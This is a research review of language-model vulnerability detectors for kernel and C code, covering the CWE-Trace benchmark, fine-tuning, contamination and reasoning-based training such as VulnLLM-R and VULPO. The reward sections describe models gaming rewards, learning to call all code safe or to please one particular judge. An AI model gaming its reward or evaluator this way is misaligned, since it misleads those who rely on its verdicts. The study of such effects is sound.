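Zibaeirad and Vieira built their benchmark, CWE-Trace, from the vulnerable and fixed code for 417 kernel CVEs, which gives 834 samples. Of these, 628 come from CVEs up to 2024 and cover 74 CWE types, and 206 come from 2025 CVEs and cover 19 types. Two reviewers checked 1,020 candidates and dropped changes unrelated to security, flaws whose context they couldn't reconstruct, and CWE types with only one example.

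Most benchmarks show the model a lone function. CWE-Trace adds the type definitions, macros and other functions that a reader needs to see the flaw. CVE-2024-41010 is a good example, simplified here:

```c
/* tcx.h */
struct tcx_entry { bool miniq_active; };    /* fix: u32 miniq_active */

/* sch_ingress.c */
tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);          /* fix: tcx_miniq_inc(entry) */
```

In the second file, `miniq_active` can hold only yes or no, but several parts of the kernel can use the same entry at once. If one of them finishes and clears the flag, the kernel may free memory that another still needs. The fix turns the flag into a counter. A model that sees only `sch_ingress.c` cannot spot this use-after-free.

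Zibaeirad and Vieira asked each model two yes/no questions about every sample, one open and one naming the CWE type to look for. They counted missing verdicts as errors. For the vulnerable samples, they also asked for a ranked list of likely CWE types. They gave no worked examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

They first tested eight untuned models. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) with LoRA, separately on each of five datasets. The datasets were Devign, PrimeVul, MegaVul, the copy of Big-Vul that goes with LineVul, and VDISC, which has 1.29 million functions and labels for five CWE types.

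### Accuracy close to 50%

Guessing, or giving the same answer every time, scores 50% on this test. The table shows the untuned models. A positive decision bias means a model leans towards "vulnerable".

| Untuned model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, up to 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Decision bias, up to 2024 | Decision bias, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 7 | 50.2% | 53.9% | +67.8 | +55.3 |
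| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 51.3% | 50.5% | +43.0 | +27.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not published | 49.6% | 51.5% | −85.5 | −89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 49.7% | 51.5% | −41.4 | −53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 50.0% | 49.8% | +94.8 | +90.8 |
| Mistral | 7 | 48.2% | 49.8% | +11.9 | −4.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 | 40.8% | 41.3% | −33.1 | −41.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 14.3% | 9.5% | −26.9 | −14.1 |

CodeLlama has the best average over the two periods, 52.1%. That average gives the 206 newer samples as much weight as the 628 older ones, and counting every sample equally would lower it to 51.1%. The two lowest scores are largely due to missing verdicts. Naming the CWE type didn't help much, raising CodeLlama's accuracy by 4.5 points and lowering Llama's by 4.9.

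The next table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the 2025 samples, followed by their decision bias.

| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 51.0% / −47 | 44.2% / −87 | 47.6% / −95 |
| PrimeVul | 47.6% / −69 | 49.3% / −95 | 43.7% / −87 |
| MegaVul | 38.6% / −16 | 46.4% / −61 | 26.2% / −52 |
| Devign | 48.5% / −93 | 0.7% / −2 | 22.1% / −15 |
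| VDISC | 47.8% / −50 | 49.8% / +96 | 24.8% / −38 |

The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3 trained on Big-Vul, averaged 50.4% over the two periods.

With 206 samples, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points. The true margin is probably smaller, because a model that gives both versions of a pair the same verdict always gets exactly one right. The test is large enough to show that a model is not a good detector, but too small to distinguish 50% accuracy from 54%. CodeLlama's 53.9% is also the highest of eight scores, so it is probably partly due to luck.

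### What the training changed

Fine-tuning raised Qwen3's average accuracy from 11.9% to as much as 50.4%, largely because the model learned to give usable verdicts. The untuned model gave one on only about a third of the questions, while the version trained on Big-Vul gave one on 98%. That version was right on about 52% of the questions it answered, which is hardly better than guessing.

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning moves a model's threshold without improving its understanding of the code. Suppose a model gives both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function a 40% chance of being vulnerable. It clears both at a 50% threshold and flags both at a 30% threshold, so either way it gets one right and one wrong. To get both right, a model must give the vulnerable version a higher probability than the fixed one.

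The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the study measured only the final verdicts. Llama trained on PrimeVul flagged none of the 2025 samples when asked the open question, so its accuracy would be 50% whether or not it gave the vulnerable versions slightly higher probabilities. Measuring how often the models give the vulnerable version a higher probability than the other would settle this.

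The paper also argues that a base model's bias largely survives fine-tuning, but its figures don't support this well. On the 2025 samples, Llama's bias went from −53 to −95 after training on PrimeVul and to +96 after training on VDISC. Fourteen of the 15 fine-tuned models lean towards "safe". The paper says fine-tuning often amplifies DeepSeek-R1's tendency to flag code, but all five fine-tuned DeepSeek models lean towards "safe". The fine-tuned models' bias does persist over time, changing by less than 14 points between the older samples and those from 2025 in 14 of the 15 models.

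The mix of training code doesn't fully explain whether a fine-tuned model leans toward calling code vulnerable or safe. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the vulnerable functions in Devign so that about 62% of the training examples were vulnerable. Qwen3 trained on that data still flagged only 1% of the vulnerable 2025 samples when asked the open question. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, and those models flagged nearly all fixed code.

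Another problem with the DeepSeek comparison is that the untuned model has 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones have 32 billion. The paper gives no detection scores for an untuned 32-billion-parameter version. It reports that fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek's scores by 0.6 to 29.1 points, but those figures match the gaps between the fine-tuned 32-billion models and the untuned 7-billion one on the older samples. The reported loss therefore mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the difference between the 7-billion and 32-billion models.

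The training itself may also have failed. When Zibaeirad and Vieira tested the models on balanced data from the training domain, accuracy stayed near chance even on the training examples. Other teams' fine-tuned models do much better on code resembling their training data. In tests by Li, Qi and colleagues, for example, models of similar size reached a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute their result to weak and biased labels, but they also used a single LoRA recipe and one pass through the data, and the models might have learned more with a different recipe. Llama's unusable answers after training on Devign also suggest a failed run.

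### How close the models came to the right CWE type

The study also measures how far a wrong CWE answer is from the right one. If p is the predicted type and g is the correct one, their lowest common ancestor is the most specific entry that sits above both, or is one of them. The distance is the number of steps up from p to that ancestor plus the number of steps down to g:

distance(p, g) = up(p, ancestor) + down(ancestor, g)

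A second number shows whether the answer was too general or too specific:

depth gap = depth(p) − depth(g)

Suppose the correct type is out-of-bounds write, CWE-787.

| Model's answer | Distance | Depth gap | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 0 | 0 | Exact |
| CWE-119, improper operations on memory buffers | 1 | −1 | Too general |
| CWE-122, heap overflow | 1 | +1 | Too specific |
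| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 2 | 0 | Lateral |

On the 2025 flaws, 86.5% of the untuned models' answers were lateral errors and 4.2% were exact. Most of the wrong answers must have been more distant relatives of the correct type than siblings, because siblings are two steps apart and the average distance was 4.95 for Llama and 6.22 for Qwen3-Coder. Zibaeirad and Vieira instead conclude that the models reach the right level of detail and then pick the wrong sibling.

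The paper's abstract puts the exact-match accuracy of the first-ranked type below 1.3%, but the body reports 14.7% for GPT-4.1-mini on the 2025 flaws. The lower figure may describe the older samples, which have 74 types instead of 19, but the abstract doesn't limit it to them. Even 14.7% is poor. The paper's counts for each type imply that 35 of the 103 flaws from 2025 are use-after-free (CWE-416), so a model that always gave that answer would be right 34% of the time.

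StarCoder2 was best at naming the broad category at the top of the hierarchy for the 2025 flaws, with 61.0%. Always choosing the most common category, which covers mistakes in managing a resource over its lifetime, would score almost as well, at 60.2%.

Fine-tuning helped with some classification tasks. The fine-tuned DeepSeek models named the broad category of 2025 flaws 9 to 26 points more accurately than the untuned one. The models also differ in size, which may account for part of the gap, and naming the most common category more often would also raise the score. Training on VDISC helped models name the exact type, but only for the five types labeled in that dataset. The older samples contain 15 flaws of those types. After training, Qwen3 and DeepSeek each named five more of them correctly, and Llama named four more. On all other types the models did about as well as before or slightly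 worse, and their wrong answers were less often related to the right one.

Training on Devign's yes/no labels, by contrast, cost Llama 49 points on broad categories.

### Whether seeing a CVE in training helps

About 60% of the older CVEs in CWE-Trace also appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets. If the models had memorised these CVEs, they should have gained more on them than on the others. Qwen3 trained on Big-Vul gained 33.2 points on the CVEs it had seen and 36.0 on the rest. DeepSeek lost accuracy on both groups. Llama stayed about level on the CVEs it had seen and lost accuracy on the others, so it could have benefited slightly from seeing them. Qwen3 also gained almost as much on CWE types missing from its training labels as on types it had trained on.

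Zibaeirad and Vieira's main explanation is that a shared CVE number doesn't mean shared code. They checked eight CVEs that appear in both Big-Vul and CWE-Trace, and in all eight the vulnerable function was in the part of Big-Vul held out from training. The model had therefore trained only on safe functions from the same fixes. This is a good reason not to treat a shared CVE number as proof of contamination.

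They also estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping training samples were useless for memorisation, but their figures give 43%. Their table lists 84 samples with the wrong CWE type and 49 from Big-Vul, with 11 in both groups, for a total of 122. Samples with the wrong CWE type also keep their "vulnerable" label, so a model could still memorise that the code is vulnerable.

A simpler explanation is that models that barely learned their training data memorized little of it. When models do fit the data, leaked examples clearly help. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) fine-tuned CodeT5+ for ten passes through training data that included 20% to 100% of the test set. F1 rose almost linearly with the share leaked on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul.

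The *PatchCon* experiments show a related effect for CVEs, using small detectors trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed kernel functions from CVEs published up to January 2024. A random split put different functions from the same CVE in the training and test sets. The table gives the paired accuracy of PatchCon and two other detectors trained on the same pairs, DELTA and SCL-CVD.

| Detector | CVE also in training data | CVE not in training data | CVEs from May 2025 | Pairs reversed, May 2025 |
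|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCon | 37.3% | 24.0% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| DELTA | 23.3% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| SCL-CVD | 16.2% | 11.7% | 13.5% | 2.7% |

All three did better when the training data included another function from the same CVE. Some of the gap may have a different cause, because only CVEs that supply several pairs can appear in both the training and test sets, and those CVEs may differ from the rest.

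PatchCon has the highest paired accuracy on the 2025 flaws, but it classified 18 of the 111 pairs correctly and reversed 12, a difference that could easily be chance. DELTA classified 14 correctly and reversed 2, and SCL-CVD classified 15 correctly and reversed 3. Those splits are unlikely to be chance, so these two older detectors do seem to have learned something that carries over to new flaws. Each has an ordinary accuracy of about 55%.

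The PatchCon results also include probabilities, which the CWE-Trace results do not. On its ordinary test set, PatchCon gave the vulnerable version a probability of being vulnerable 0.18 higher than the fixed one, but on the 2025 flaws the difference was only 0.03. A badly placed threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker result on the 2025 flaws.

A language model may also have read about a CVE before any fine-tuning. CWE-Trace tests for this by comparing scores on older and newer samples, and the untuned models averaged 44.3% on the older ones and 44.7% on those from 2025. Because these models performed at chance even on the older samples, the result is weak evidence about models that can do the task. The two sets also differ in length, with vulnerable code averaging 109 lines in samples up to 2024 and 61 lines in those from 2025. CWE-Trace could only estimate that Qwen3's training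 data end in late 2024 or early 2025, so the model may have seen some of the "new" flaws. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of Java code, instead splits its test CVEs at each model's own cutoff.

More capable systems give mixed evidence. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent at its highest reasoning setting reproduced 58.6% of the kernel flaws fixed before its cutoff and 52.4% of those fixed later, a gap well within chance for 100 cases. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), agents did worse at repairing newer CVEs, mainly because they knew the projects less well. Qwen3-Coder needed an average of 10.3 steps to reach its first successful edit on newer CVEs and 6.4 on older ones. A model can therefore benefit from having read a project's code even if it has never seen the fix.

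### Other tests on new vulnerabilities

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) ran a broader test on 100 Linux and 100 Chromium CVEs published from May 2025 onwards. They extracted all 13,326 functions in the affected files, about 2% of which were vulnerable. They tested LineVul and ReVeal, an older detector that represents code as a graph, each trained separately on four datasets.

The eight trained detectors had F1 scores of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.04 for flagging every function. Their paired accuracy stayed below 5.5%. LineVul trained on Big-Vul had an F1 of 0.91 on Big-Vul but 0.07 on these newer vulnerabilities. It flagged a vulnerable function in 76% of the Chromium CVEs and in none of the Linux ones, so results from a single project, including those from CWE-Trace, which covers only the Linux kernel, may not carry over to others.

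Lu and Lagaisse also prompted four untuned open models with 16 to 32 billion parameters. None had an F1 above 0.06 when failed responses counted as errors, and step-by-step prompts gave no consistent improvement. For example, a step-by-step prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 from 0.06 to 0.08 on the questions it answered properly, but its paired accuracy fell from 3.1% to 1.7%. They limited each reply to 384 tokens and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so this was a weak test of reasoning.

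Two other studies moved the test forward in time without guaranteeing that the underlying model had never seen the code:

- *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) covers seven trained detectors on 20 CVEs from 2024. None did well, though PDBERT and another pre-trained detector, PILOT, were steadier than the rest. Twenty CVEs are too few to rank them.
- *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2026) uses LoRA to train a model on one period between 2018 and 2024 and test it on the next. Average F1 was 0.65 to 0.67 whether the periods lasted one month or twelve. If half the test code was vulnerable, flagging everything would score 0.67.

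*VULPO* (2025) got better results with Qwen3-4B, one of the base models in CWE-Trace, by training it on written explanations of flaws instead of bare labels and giving it code with context from the surrounding project. On fixes made after those in the training data, the share of pairs the model judged correctly rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, while the share it reversed fell slightly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good explanations raised the correct share to 22.6%. The models ranked similarly on CVEs fixed after every model's cutoff, but that test had only 31 pairs, too few to show how large the gain is on new flaws.

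Model size may also matter. Shu and colleagues tested a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which reached an F1 of 0.78 on functions from 2024 and 2025 when its prompt included worked examples. In their main test, the same examples had raised its accuracy from 59% to 72%, so fine-tuning does not explain the whole result.

Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, tested newer models without fine-tuning on 100 kernel CVEs published in June 2026. They ran the Claude Code agent with four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and gave it written procedures for finding flaws. The agent located the vulnerable function in 24.4% of runs, and in 11.1% it also named the right statement and CWE type. This task is much harder than answering yes or no, and the runs covered only vulnerable code, so they give no false-positive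 rate to compare with CWE-Trace. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was released in August 2026, after the CVEs were public.

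## Training detectors to reason before they answer

Detectors trained only on yes/no labels tend to fail on fixed code and on new vulnerabilities. Researchers have therefore tried training small models to write out an analysis before giving a verdict. This usually lowers scores on code that resembles the training data and helps a little on unfamiliar code, but the models still struggle to tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

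### What an explanation adds to a label

The label on `get_value` only marks the function as vulnerable, and a model can learn to predict the label from unrelated clues such as the function's length. An explanation might add that the `if` line stops large indexes but lets negative ones through, so the next line reads memory before the array begins. To predict those words, a model has to connect the check with the read. The fixed version needs a different explanation, although its code is almost identical.

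Writing an analysis can also help when the model is in use, as step-by-step prompts did for GPT-4. *VULPO* describes CVE-2025-21982, a flaw in a Linux driver. The driver calls a helper, `devm_kasprintf`, and uses the result without checking for a null pointer. That helper calls a second helper, which returns null when memory runs out. Qwen3-4B consistently judged the driver function safe when the prompt contained only that function, but found the missing check when the prompt included the code of both helpers. A detector has to follow the null value from one function to the next, which is hard without intermediate steps.

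Researchers train detectors to reason in two ways. In reasoning distillation, a larger "teacher" model writes analyses and a small model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the small model writes its own analyses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is still rare in this field. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used the method to analyse vulnerabilities. Fifteen were about fuzzing and only three about detecting flaws directly.

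### How VulnLLM-R learned from two larger models

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, applied distillation to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models that reason by default. The recipe has five steps:

1. Collect about 13,000 samples of Python, C and C++ code from six datasets, roughly half of them vulnerable. The safe half mixes fixed versions with ordinary functions.
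2. Ask each teacher about every sample eight times.
3. Keep the shortest analysis that ends in the correct answer and discard the wrong ones.
4. Where all the attempts fail, give the teachers written guidance and ask again. The team wrote 73 rules for 19 CWE types. One of them tells the model to check both the lower and the upper bound of an array index, which is the rule that `get_value` breaks.
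5. Train the small model on the full analyses, then train it again on summaries that DeepSeek-R1 wrote of them.

The guidance produced about 30% more usable training data. Nie and colleagues left it out of the final training prompts, so the small model had to learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

Several simpler training methods failed. Training on PrimeVul as published produced poor models, which the team blamed on wrong labels and missing context. They then used three large models to assess whether each function's code was enough to tell if it was vulnerable, checked the doubtful cases by hand, and removed the undecidable functions. Using only the fixed versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples also failed, because the model learned shortcuts from the few lines that differed. The teacher models' analyses stayed long even when the prompt asked for brevity, and cutting them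 off partway broke their logic and made the student model worse.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar code

To measure what the reasoning contributes, Nie and colleagues also trained a version that gives only the answer, and a version that learned from the teachers' raw analyses, including the wrong ones. The table shows F1 scores. A model gets credit for a flaw only if it names the correct CWE type.

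| Version | Python, all types | Python, unseen types | C, all types | C, unseen types | Java (no Java in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw analyses | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |
| Full recipe | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |

Nie and colleagues write that the full recipe beats the answer-only version, but in their table this is true only for unseen CWE types and for Java. Across all types, the answer-only version leads by 7 points on Python and 5 on C. Raw analyses did worse than no analyses in four of the five columns, so the filtering, guidance and summaries matter a great deal. The published numbers don't separate their effects, although the paper's charts show an improvement at each stage.

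The gains on unfamiliar code may be smaller than they look. The Python test has only 142 functions, and six of its 24 CWE types are unseen, so the result for unseen types probably comes from a few dozen functions. An answer-only model may also be unlikely to name a CWE number that never appeared in its training data, even when it has detected the flaw. The Java test consists entirely of Juliet programs. The training data included Juliet's C and C++ programs, so the model had already seen this style of artificial flaw, though not in Java.

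The model also beat all the larger models in the comparison, which were its two teachers as well as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This result is easy to overrate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and o3 from April 2025, and much stronger models had replaced both by December 2026. Nie and colleagues describe Claude as a non-reasoning model whose answers averaged 283 tokens, so they evidently ran it without its optional reasoning mode. VulnLLM-R also had the advantage over the commercial models of having trained on other samples from the test datasets.

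With the same recipe, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 8 points higher than one with 7 billion on C and C++, 2 points higher on Python and barely higher on Java. Asking the model the same question up to 16 times and taking a majority vote made little difference.

Some remaining errors come from missing context. VulnLLM-R flagged a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it, because an attacker could replace the file with a link after the check and before the open. This is a real type of flaw (CWE-367), but the function probably writes only to protected kernel directories, where ordinary users cannot create links. The function's code alone doesn't show this.

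### VulnLLM-R as an agent

To supply such context, Nie and colleagues built an agent around the model. A program maps which functions call which, then selects every function that outside input can reach. For each one, the agent shows the model the functions along three randomly chosen call paths leading to it. The model can then request the code of any other function by name, for a limited number of rounds. The team trained the model on recordings of o3 using the same tools, keeping only the runs that ended in a correct verdict.

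They tested the agent on five projects from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The projects contain 25 known vulnerabilities among about 8,800 selected functions. The agent found far more of the vulnerabilities than the static analyser CodeQL, which found two. It finished each project within an hour. Fuzzers ran for 24 hours per test program and found relatively few.

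The same agent found slightly more flaws with o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with VulnLLM-R, mainly in the web server Nginx, but those two models also raised many more false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two known flaws, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. The scoring rule favors models that flag many functions, because a flaw counts as found if the model flags any function that the official fix changed. Flagging 55% of functions at random would find, on average, 55% of flaws whose fix changed one function. The team also ran its agent on the current versions of five popular projects and found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities, but does not report how many false alarms the agent raised.

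### When the reward is only a right answer

Unlike distillation, which teaches a model to imitate another model, reinforcement learning lets it try its own approaches, usually with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, perhaps eight, and a program scores each one. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers that of answers below it. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

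The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the reward. *VULPO* first tried two obvious rewards on Qwen3-4B, one for the right verdict and one for the right CWE type. Both made the model worse.

Training that rewards a detector only for the right verdict reinforces correct verdicts equally, whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound. *VULPO* examined 5,527 answers in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly called code vulnerable. The CWE type was right in 1,907 of them, or 35%. Some of these still gave the wrong cause, and some answers with the wrong type gave the right cause. Overall, only about a third of the 5,527 answers identified the real flaw.

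A reward for the right CWE type fails for a different reason. Suppose the model thinks a function has probability p of being vulnerable, and would name the right type with probability c if it is. Answering "safe" earns the reward with probability 1 − p. Flagging the function and naming a type earns it with probability p × c. Flagging therefore pays only if

p × c > 1 − p

p > 1 / (1 + c)

When c is 0.35, as it is for DeepSeek-R1's answers, the model should flag a function only if it is at least 74% sure the function is vulnerable. But a model that can barely distinguish a vulnerable function from its fix has a p close to 50% for both, so its best strategy is to answer "safe" every time, as Qwen3-4B learned to do.

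Nie and colleagues had the same problem when they tried reinforcement learning on VulnLLM-R. Their reward gave partial credit for a correct "vulnerable" verdict with the wrong type, but the model still began to miss far more flaws. They used only samples that the teachers couldn't solve, which probably made the problem worse. When every answer in a group was wrong, the scores were equal and the model got no signal. Answering "safe" was also an easy way to avoid the penalty for a wrong type. They dropped reinforcement learning from the recipe.

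### Rewarding the reasoning

*VULPO* replaces both rewards with a score from a second language model, which acts as a judge. The judge sees the CVE description, the developer's commit message and the fix, and grades three things:

reward = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning

The verdict scores +1 if the model identifies the flaw in question (or, for fixed code, does not claim that it is still there) and −1 otherwise. Location and reasoning each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and count only if the verdict is right. The table shows the three rewards for possible answers about `get_value`, which is labeled CWE-129.

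| Answer | Right-verdict reward | Right-CWE reward | Judged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, CWE-129: a negative index passes the check | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Vulnerable, CWE-839: the check has no minimum | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Vulnerable, CWE-125: the read may leave the array | 1 | 0 | 0.7, with half marks for location and reasoning |
| Vulnerable, CWE-476: `array` may be null | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

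Under the judged reward, an answer that identifies the flaw's real cause scores well whatever CWE number it uses, and a lucky guess scores no better than a miss.

Two weights adjust the size of the reward. One makes vulnerable samples count for more than fixed ones, which offsets the incentive to call everything safe. In the simplified calculation above, a weight w on vulnerable code lowers the threshold for flagging to 1 / (1 + w × c). The other makes questions the model mostly gets wrong count for more than easy ones. Using both weights raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 19.9% to 22.6%, while either one alone added less than a percentage point. Most of the improvement over verdict-only rewards came from grading the reasoning.

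Without some distillation before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B produced too few good answers for the reward to reinforce. One to three passes through DeepSeek-R1's analyses were enough. More passes made the reinforcement learning less effective, probably because the model's answers became too uniform.

The table shows how the models did on 985 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ code, with part of the surrounding project included in each prompt. The last column is VP-S, the percentage of pairs in which the model labeled both versions correctly minus the percentage in which it labeled both incorrectly.

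| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | VP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 4 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after distillation | 4 | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 4 | 22.6% | 6.2% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Not published | 16.0% | 1.1% | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 22.2% | 2.6% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | About 150 times the size of Qwen3-4B | 22.5% | 2.0% | 20.5 |
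| VulnLLM-R | 7 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 1.5 |

The small model gets as many pairs right as DeepSeek-V3.1, which is remarkable for its size. But it reverses three times as many, so the large model is better at telling the two versions apart. *VULPO* emphasizes a second measure, the share of pairs that a model gets right at least once in eight attempts. The small model leads on this by 12 points, but a model can also raise its score by varying its answers.

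Reinforcement learning could have taught the model to write answers that only one particular judge would accept. To check, the researchers scored its answers again with a different judge model, and the share of pairs it got right barely changed (22.3%). They also checked 400 of the main judge's decisions by hand and found one mistake. A weaker judge, GPT-4.1 mini, made 59 mistakes, often because it accepted an answer that mentioned the right kind of flaw but explained it wrongly.

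The trained model compared best with the larger ones on flaws that depend on timing or on how long memory stays valid. In one Linux keyboard driver, a function sets a brightness value under a lock, releases the lock, and schedules work for later. If someone unplugs the keyboard before that work runs, the work uses memory that the kernel has freed. The model explained that the lock protects the value but doesn't stop the kernel from freeing the memory. All the models did badly on missing access checks (CWE-284), where nothing in the code looks dangerous and the detector must infer what the programmer left out.

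### R2Vul and a detector built to train other models

R2Vul, a system from 2025, combines the two methods. According to *VULPO*, R2Vul's teacher model receives the true label and writes one analysis supporting it and another supporting the opposite label. The small model trains to prefer the first. On *VULPO*'s pairs, the published 7-billion-parameter R2Vul model got 3.8% right and reversed 9.6%, which is worse than guessing between the two versions. Qwen3-4B trained with R2Vul's method got 5.4% right and reversed 8.0%, worse than the untuned model.

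Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) also tested R2Vul, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, and found a similar weakness. Its precision was 74% on its own benchmark but 50% to 52% on three others. About half the code samples in those three seem to be vulnerable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 50% on one of them while flagging 95% of the flaws. If so, flagging samples at random would have been about as precise as R2Vul on those three benchmarks.

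Wu and colleagues built a detector from Qwen3-8B to score code written by a model, so that reinforcement learning could make that code safer. They tested the detector after each training stage on the same four benchmarks. The last column gives an estimate of how much safe code each version flags as vulnerable, assuming that half the test code is vulnerable.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe code flagged (estimate) |
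|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-8B | 62% | 56% | 0.58 | 34% |
| Trained on labels only | 62% | 49% | 0.54 | 30% |
| Trained on analyses by GPT-4.1 | 64% | 63% | 0.63 | 35% |
| Analyses, then reinforcement learning | 59% | 81% | 0.68 | 56% |

Training on labels alone made Qwen3-8B worse. The model can reason without further training, and the labels may have taught it to skip the reasoning. Training on analyses raised recall by 7 points over the untuned model, with almost no increase in false alarms.

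The reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for a correct verdict. It raised F1 by 5 points, but the estimate suggests that the model mainly became more likely to flag code, because false alarms grew slightly more than recall did. The final F1 of 0.68 is barely above the 0.67 that flagging everything would score on balanced data. It still beat GPT-4.1 (0.66) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.65), as Wu and colleagues reported. Each prompt also named the CWE type to look for, and without that hint the final model's F1 was 0.64.

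### Explicit reasoning in TrapEval

Huang and colleagues trained each of their five models a second time on the same functions, this time to write an analysis before the verdict. As before, the safe examples are unrelated functions in V2N and fixed versions of the vulnerable functions in V2P. The table shows averages over the five models. The gap is the share of flaws found minus the share of safe code flagged, so a detector that guesses has a gap of zero.

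| Training data | Test data | Verdict only: flaws found / safe code flagged | Gap | With reasoning: flaws found / safe code flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2N | V2N | 83% / 25% | 58.7 | 58% / 26% | 32.6 |
| V2P | V2P | 71% / 61% | 9.5 | 52% / 47% | 5.5 |
| V2N | V2P | 97% / 95% | 2.7 | 60% / 56% | 4.5 |
| V2P | V2N | 76% / 76% | 0.5 | 53% / 51% | 2.1 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the drop in false alarms on fixed code, from 95% to 56%. But the models also found far fewer flaws, so most of the drop comes from flagging less code of every kind. Models that wrote out their reasoning did clearly worse than those that did not when the test resembled the training data, and slightly better, though still close to guessing, when it differed. One of the five models, DeepSeek-LLM, has almost identical scores on fixed code whichever dataset it trained on, which may be a reporting error.

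Reasoning also made the models less sensitive to how the code was written. Rewriting the test code without changing its behaviour lowered the verdict-only models' F1 by 4 to 7 points, but changed the reasoning models' scores by about 1 point, sometimes upwards. The reasoning models did not do measurably better on pairs whose two versions differ more, though Huang and colleagues warn that the models' scores may have been too low for a pattern to appear. Low scores may also explain the small changes in the rewriting test, since a model near chance has little accuracy to lose.

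To learn why the reasoning models failed, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-plus each wrong analysis, the code and a reference explanation, and asked for the cause of the mistake. The same model drew up a list of error types from a sample of about 3,000 causes, then assigned every failure to one of them. Two frequent types, misreading control flow and inventing behaviour of library functions, can produce a fluent analysis with the wrong verdict. For example, a model might misread the control flow in `get_value` and conclude that a negative index reaches `return -1`. In the driver from CVE-2025-21982, it might wrongly assume that `devm_kasprintf` never returns null.

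### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how familiar the test code is explain part of the disagreement. Both Nie and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found that training on answers alone works better on code like the training data, while training on analyses works better on unfamiliar code. They reach opposite conclusions largely because Nie and colleagues emphasise the unfamiliar code and Huang and colleagues emphasise the lost recall.

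The size of the benefit still differs, and the teachers' instructions may be one reason.

| Study | Teacher | What the teacher knew | Which analyses the team kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | The code, plus written rules for hard cases | Those with the right answer |
| *VULPO* | DeepSeek-R1 | The code and its context | Those that a judge found correct about the cause |
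| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The code, the label and the CWE type | No filter described |
| Huang and colleagues | A large model such as GPT-5.4 | The code, the label, the CWE type and the commit message | No filter described |

A teacher model that is given the label can write a convincing analysis without finding the flaw in the code, and a student trained on that analysis learns to do the same. Wrong labels make this worse. Huang and colleagues took many functions from DiverseVul and CVEfixes, where audits rejected a large share of the "vulnerable" labels. For a function like `print_value`, whose only change was an added space, their teacher had to explain a flaw that does not exist. A teacher that saw only the code would probably have called the function safe, and the sample would have been dropped because that answer didn't match the label.

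*VULPO* comes closest to testing this idea. R2Vul's teacher knew the label, and Qwen3-4B trained with R2Vul's method got 5.4% of pairs right. When *VULPO* applied the same kind of preference training to its own data, the model got 15.1% right, so the training algorithm probably does not explain the low score. *VULPO* was evaluating a rival method, so the comparison is not neutral. Wu and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea, since their teacher knew the label and its analyses still improved the detector.

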